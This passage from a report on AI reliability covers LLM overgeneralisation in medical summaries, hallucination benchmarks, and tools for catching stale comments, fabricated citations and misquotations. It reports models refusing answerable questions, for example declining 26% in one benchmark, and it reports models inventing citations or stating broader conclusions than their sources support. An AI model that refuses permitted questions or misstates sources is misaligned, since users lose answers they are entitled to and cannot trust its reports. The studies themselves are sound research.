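When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B summarised medical abstracts, the share of texts with such broad conclusions was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among the summaries than among the originals. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. The odds were 1.9 times as high with a prompt that told them not to introduce inaccuracies as with a plain request.

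The researchers also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the difference in how often they drew one was smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, the experts' odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The models' odds would be 4.85 times that, or 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of summaries, a little over twice as many.

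This measure depends partly on grammar, and a present-tense claim can be justified. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether each broader claim went beyond the original, not whether it was true. But tense matters for outdated sources, because changing "closed after 30 seconds in our test" to "closes after 30 seconds" removes the information about when the claim was true.

Later research suggests that the loss can begin with how a model interprets the original. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how lay people, scientists and two leading models understood general claims that give no quantity, such as "the treatment reduces pain". It concluded that models may read such claims more broadly than their authors intend. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all articles in most of the fields it examined,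 so a summary with no hedges has probably lost something. Neither paper repeats the 2025 comparison with the leading models of late 2026, and none of these studies counted version numbers lost from technical documentation.

### Error rates in late 2026

The best models now guess less than they did a year ago, though the figures depend heavily on what counts as an error. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions and measures recall rather than how well models use a source. Its net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" has a different base:

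$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get fully right, not among all its answers.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was below the top three. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have got fewer than half the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon best combined a low hallucination rate, 11%, with a high net score, 54, which was the highest of any model.

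When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. In April 2026, the best net score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.5 scored only 20 despite having the highest accuracy. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The latest version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement.

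A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. In the September results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but wasn't near the top for accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues more generally that a system that never answers can top a leaderboard while showing nothing about its ability. It recommends reporting calibration and the abstention rate alongside the score.

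Models can be too cautious even when they are given a source. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 26% of questions even though the context contained enough information to answer them.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests agents on longer financial tasks based on real requests and counts the responses that contain at least one hallucinated claim. Four GPT models running in Codex each made such a claim in at most 3.1% of responses, while eight other systems each did so in at least 16.5%. Ordinary grading, which checks only whether the agent completed the task, hid much of this difference. It ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first and GPT-5.6 Sol fifth. When graders also deducted points for hallucinated claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell to fourth and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to first. This supports the complaint about scoring, at least for how tests rank systems.

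These percentages can't be ranked together because a long financial response has many places where a false claim could appear, while a quiz answer has only one. Valjakka and colleagues also found that changing how a test labels hallucinations can change which kinds of error it reports.

Current models still differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them decline any question. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that declining was the only good response, the rates rose by an average of only 5 percentage points.

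## What reduces these errors, and what does each measure miss?

If an outdated docstring lists `None` as the return value of `find_user`, a model that reads it has no obvious reason to decline a question about the function, so making models more cautious won't prevent the error. Someone has to find and correct the docstring. That won't prevent invented quotations, though, and catching those requires checking the answer itself.

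### Finding outdated lines

A simple check for an instruction file is whether the things it names still exist. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran this check on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. They used DOCER, an existing program for checking README files and wikis, without adapting it to instruction files.

DOCER picks out words that look like the names of functions, files or other parts of the code. It searches for each name in the project's current source and in the version from when someone added the instruction file. If the name appears only in the older version, DOCER flags the reference as stale. One `CLAUDE.md`, for example, still named `send_risk_lookup`, a function that its project had removed.

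Of 18,048 references that were valid at the start, DOCER flagged 230, or 1.27%. Some flags were wrong, because DOCER also picks up ordinary English words that happened to occur in the old code. One of the researchers inspected 50 flags and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 ambiguous. The implied rate of stale references is therefore

$$\frac{230}{18{,}048} \times \frac{32}{50} \approx 0.8\%$$

The flags appeared in 23.0% of the repositories. This figure is much higher than 0.8% because the average repository had about 50 references to check, and at least half of the affected repositories had only one flag.

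Neither figure shows how many instruction files are out of date, because DOCER checks only whether a name still exists. The instruction "Use print() for progress messages" would pass as long as the word `print` remained anywhere in the source, even if every module had moved to `logging`. DOCER can also miss a removed function if an old comment still mentions it, because it searches the text of the source files. It also doesn't cover names added to the instruction file in a later edit.

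A language model can look for problems that a search for names would miss. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used one to check 100 files from popular projects for contradictory instructions. The model flagged 28 files, but only 16 of the flags were correct. One of those 16 files gave two different folders for new components. Finding a contradiction doesn't show which line is older, and this check misses files that are consistent but disagree with the code.

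The same study found that 24 of the files had not changed since they were created, although work on all 24 projects had continued. An unchanged file is worth rereading, but it may still be accurate.

The tests with coding agents showed that correcting an outdated line is usually better than deleting it. The sentence Xu and Wu tested, which gives existing code precedence, offers some protection against outdated lines that nobody has found.

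### Rewriting outdated comments

Another way to find stale comments is to check the names in them. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) present ReCite, a tool that searches the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for comments mentioning functions that no longer exist.

Searching comments for names that match no current function produces mostly false alarms. Such a search found 8,258 mentions, but 7,177 of them had matched no function even when the programmer wrote them. Many were abbreviations or misspellings, or used a name such as `kexec()` as a verb. ReCite traces the other 1,081 through the version history to see whether someone renamed, split or removed the function. A language model then uses that history to propose a new comment. Without the history, the model reproduced the right repair in only 9 of the 71 cases where changing the name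 was enough.

ReCite proposed 869 repairs. Human reviewers checked 200 of them and judged 85 ready to use and 93 helpful but incomplete. The other 22 were outside the task, for example because the comment was a record of past changes.

In one of the incomplete repairs, ReCite updated a comment but left it wrong. The comment described a function as a helper for `amdgpu_fence_driver_init()`, which had been renamed `amdgpu_fence_driver_sw_init()`. ReCite correctly updated the name, but the renamed function now only returned 0, so it no longer had a helper and the comment should have been deleted. The repair made the error harder to catch, because every name in the comment now exists.

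ReCite may also miss about as many stale references as it finds. The researchers checked 200 of the 82,372 mentions it hadn't flagged and found two that were stale. If 1% of all the unflagged mentions are stale, ReCite missed about 820. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 2,900. Sun, Kuang and colleagues report a 98.9% detection rate, but it comes from a sample in which ReCite had flagged half the mentions, so it doesn't apply to the kernel as a whole.

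Other tools rewrite a comment when the code it describes changes. In *LLMCup*, Ge, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe a function in an Android project that used to return a set of names and now returns only true or false. Two older tools, CUP and HebCup, kept the old claim that it "returns the list of their names". The developers' own update dropped that claim but didn't mention the new return value. LLMCup has a language model write several versions of the comment and a second model choose one. It produced "returns true if successful", which the researchers judged accurate.

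In 38.3% of 8,125 Java examples, LLMCup's comment had the same words as the developers' update, compared with 25.7% for HebCup and 17.7% for CUP. The rate was 76.0% when the comment change could be inferred from the code change, and 13.5% when it couldn't.

Matching the developers' comment isn't the same as being right, as the Android example shows. In 100 cases where LLMCup's comment differed from the developers', seven graduate students rated LLMCup's slightly more consistent with the code, at 4.14 out of 5 against 3.81. But in every example a developer had already changed the comment, so the results don't show whether LLMCup can tell which comments need changing.

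### Running the code

When a comment and the code disagree, running the code shows what it does. The input has to be one for which the two readings predict different results. An existing user's id would be useless for `find_user`, because the function returns that user under both readings. A missing id separates them:

```python
try:
    print("returned", find_user("no-such-id"))
except UserNotFound:
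    print("raised UserNotFound")
```

With the current code, this prints `raised UserNotFound`. That disproves the model's answer, "It returns `None`", whether the model got it from a stale docstring or from its memory of an earlier release.

Running the code shows what it does, but not what it was meant to do. If the code raises an error when the agreed design is to return `None`, the error is evidence of a bug. A test has the same limitation, because the programmer who writes it has to assume which of the two results is correct. If the version history and the calling code don't show which was intended, only the people responsible for the project can settle it.

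*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for disagreements between code and its documentation. A language model writes tests for the behaviour the documentation describes, and a program runs them on the existing code. A failure could mean the code and documentation disagree, or just that the model wrote a bad test. The model therefore also writes a new version of the function from the documentation, and the program runs the same tests on that. CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

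One mismatch was in `startsWithAny`, a Java function from a widely used library, which checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation wrongly said that it ignored capitalization. A test that expects "HELLO World!" to start with "hell" passes on code written from that description but fails on the real function. Reading the function isn't enough to tell whether it ignores capitalization, because the comparison happens in other code that it calls. The developers later corrected the documentation by changing one word.

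The researchers tested CASCADE on 71 functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, and on functions whose documentation was presumed right. The table compares CASCADE with simply asking the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, about each function. The last two columns give the share of reported mismatches that were real, first when half of all the functions had a mismatch and then when a tenth did.

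| Method | Mismatches found | Reports that were right, half mismatched | Reports that were right, a tenth mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether code and documentation are consistent | 67% | 53% | 15% |
| Asking whether there is an inconsistency | 54% | 56% | 10% |
| CASCADE | 21% | 88% | 39% |

Reporting functions at random would be right 50% of the time in the first mix and 10% in the second, so asking this model directly was little better than chance. CASCADE's reports were much more reliable, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the mismatches. The second step accounts for many of these misses. When CASCADE reported every failed test, it found 41 mismatches and raised 27 false alarms in the evenly split set. The full procedure found 15 mismatches and raised 2 false alarms. Those two remained because the model had made the same wrong assumption in the tests and in the new code.

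Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on 34 projects in Java, C# and Rust. In nine of these, it made a total of 74 reports among 7,756 functions. Thirty of the reports were genuine, and 17 of those were minor. These figures leave out the other 25 projects, so the overall share of genuine reports may have been lower.

In the main test, the documentation was always wrong, but in real projects the fault was sometimes in the code. In Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, CASCADE found a function for random whole numbers that crashed when the lower limit was very high. According to the documentation, the function should have worked across the full range of numbers, and the code was wrong. A tool that automatically rewrote documentation to match the code would have described this bug as intended behavior.

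A refund policy or a medical guideline can't be run this way, so the equivalent step is to find out which version is in force.

### Checking quotations and links

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for its exact words. The search needs some tolerance, because a model may write straight quotation marks where the source has curly ones. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical claims backed by quotations from guidelines, first looks for an exact match. If that fails, it ignores capitalization, extra spaces and differences between types of dash and quotation mark. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces shorter than ten characters.

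That last rule can let through a misleading quotation. Suppose the manual for the fictional Larch server contains the warning "Raising the limit is not recommended on shared servers." The quotation "Raising the limit is … recommended on shared servers" passes, because both pieces are long enough and in the right order, but it reverses the meaning.

Approximate matching has a similar weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether the ideas in a research paper are new, accepts a quotation if its match score is above 0.6. If the quotation fails, it withdraws any finding that depends on that quotation. But "Larch closes idle connections after 300 seconds" shares six of its seven words with the real sentence, so approximate matching could accept it despite the wrong number.

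Developers can prevent copying errors by having the model give only the location of a passage and letting a program insert the text. The model then can't change the words, but it can still choose the wrong passage.

Opening each link catches pages that don't exist. When Rao and colleagues let models test their links before finishing an answer, few broken ones remained. But a link can fail the test even when the page exists, because some websites block automated visitors.

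References to research papers also need a search by title and author. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a program that looks for each reference in two databases of scholarly papers and scores how well the title, authors, year and place of publication match. When people checked a sample of 100 references, the program's labels were correct for 97% of those it had labelled as existing, 88% of those labelled as fabricated, and only 43% of those labelled as unresolved.

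*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a similar error rate in another automated check. A model with web search rechecked 75 references that the first check had classified as hallucinated, and found that 8 were real. In both studies, roughly one in nine flagged references was wrongly flagged, so a person should search for a flagged reference before calling it invented.

A check can also miss an invented reference. In a small pilot in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine of ten invented references but missed one whose title was very close to that of a real publication.

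A real quotation with a working link can still fail to support the claim. Suppose a model writes this about Larch:

> Larch can't keep an idle connection open for longer than 30 seconds. The documentation states: "Larch closes idle connections after 30 seconds."

The claim is false even though the quotation is exact and the link opens the right page. Thirty seconds is only the default, and the next sentence on the page is about how to change it. ChatGPT made a similar error when it credited the "balanced and fair" quotation to the wrong speaker.

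Someone therefore has to read the passage around the quotation and compare it with the claim. This takes much longer than a text search, so *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* recommends checking a sample, starting with the citations behind the most important claims. A language model can do the comparison, but it also makes mistakes, as did the one Hirsch and colleagues used to judge whether sources supported claims.

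All three checks compare an answer with its source, so an exact quotation from last year's manual can pass every one of them.

### Asking for dates and allowing "the source does not say"

A user can ask a model to give the version and date of every source it relies on, and tell it that "not in the source" is an acceptable answer. For Larch, a good reply might be, "Version 2 closes idle connections after 30 seconds, according to the release notes of March 2024. The notes do not give a maximum." This reply keeps details that summaries tend to drop, so someone who has installed version 3 can see that the figure may not apply.

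A model can invent a version number or date too, so it's safer for the software to copy the real ones from the document's records and place them beside the passage. Even then, models can give outdated answers, as the HoH results showed.

Models do decline questions when allowed to, but often the wrong ones, as the test on Arctic science showed. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have no right answer, and a model declines 50% of those and 45% of the 80 it could answer. It declines 46 questions in total but should have declined only 10 of them. Declining 46 questions at random would do almost as well, with about nine correctly declined.

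Models also decline some questions that the source does answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in *LIT-RAGBench*. They might have answered some of those questions incorrectly, so not every such refusal means one fewer correct answer.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If an instruction prevents *w* wrong answers and loses *c* correct ones, and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the total score changes by

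$$\Delta = Lw - c$$

The second step in CASCADE involves a similar trade. It prevented 25 false alarms but lost 26 genuine reports. That lowers the score by one point when *L* is 1 and raises it by 49 when *L* is 3. A developer who has to investigate every report might well accept the trade, but someone looking for every possible fault would not.

Prompts can also backfire, as the request for accuracy did in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee. Allowing a specific reply, such as "the source does not say", at least gives the model an alternative to guessing.

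In experiments such as the one by Mohamadi and colleagues, training made abstention more useful. But their gains came from training a separate model for each penalty, so a single model offered to every user of a chat service may be too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others.

Models improved on Artificial Analysis' test during 2026, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from teaching models to decline to answer.

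These results don't measure how many correct answers a current model would lose if given one sentence allowing it to answer "the source does not say". Researchers could measure this by removing the answer from half of the sources, then asking the same questions with and without the sentence. They would count both the correct answers lost and the wrong answers prevented.

That sentence can't help when an outdated source gives a clear answer. Even if the model gives the version and date of last year's Larch manual, a reader can't tell that the limit has changed unless they already know of a newer manual or check for one.
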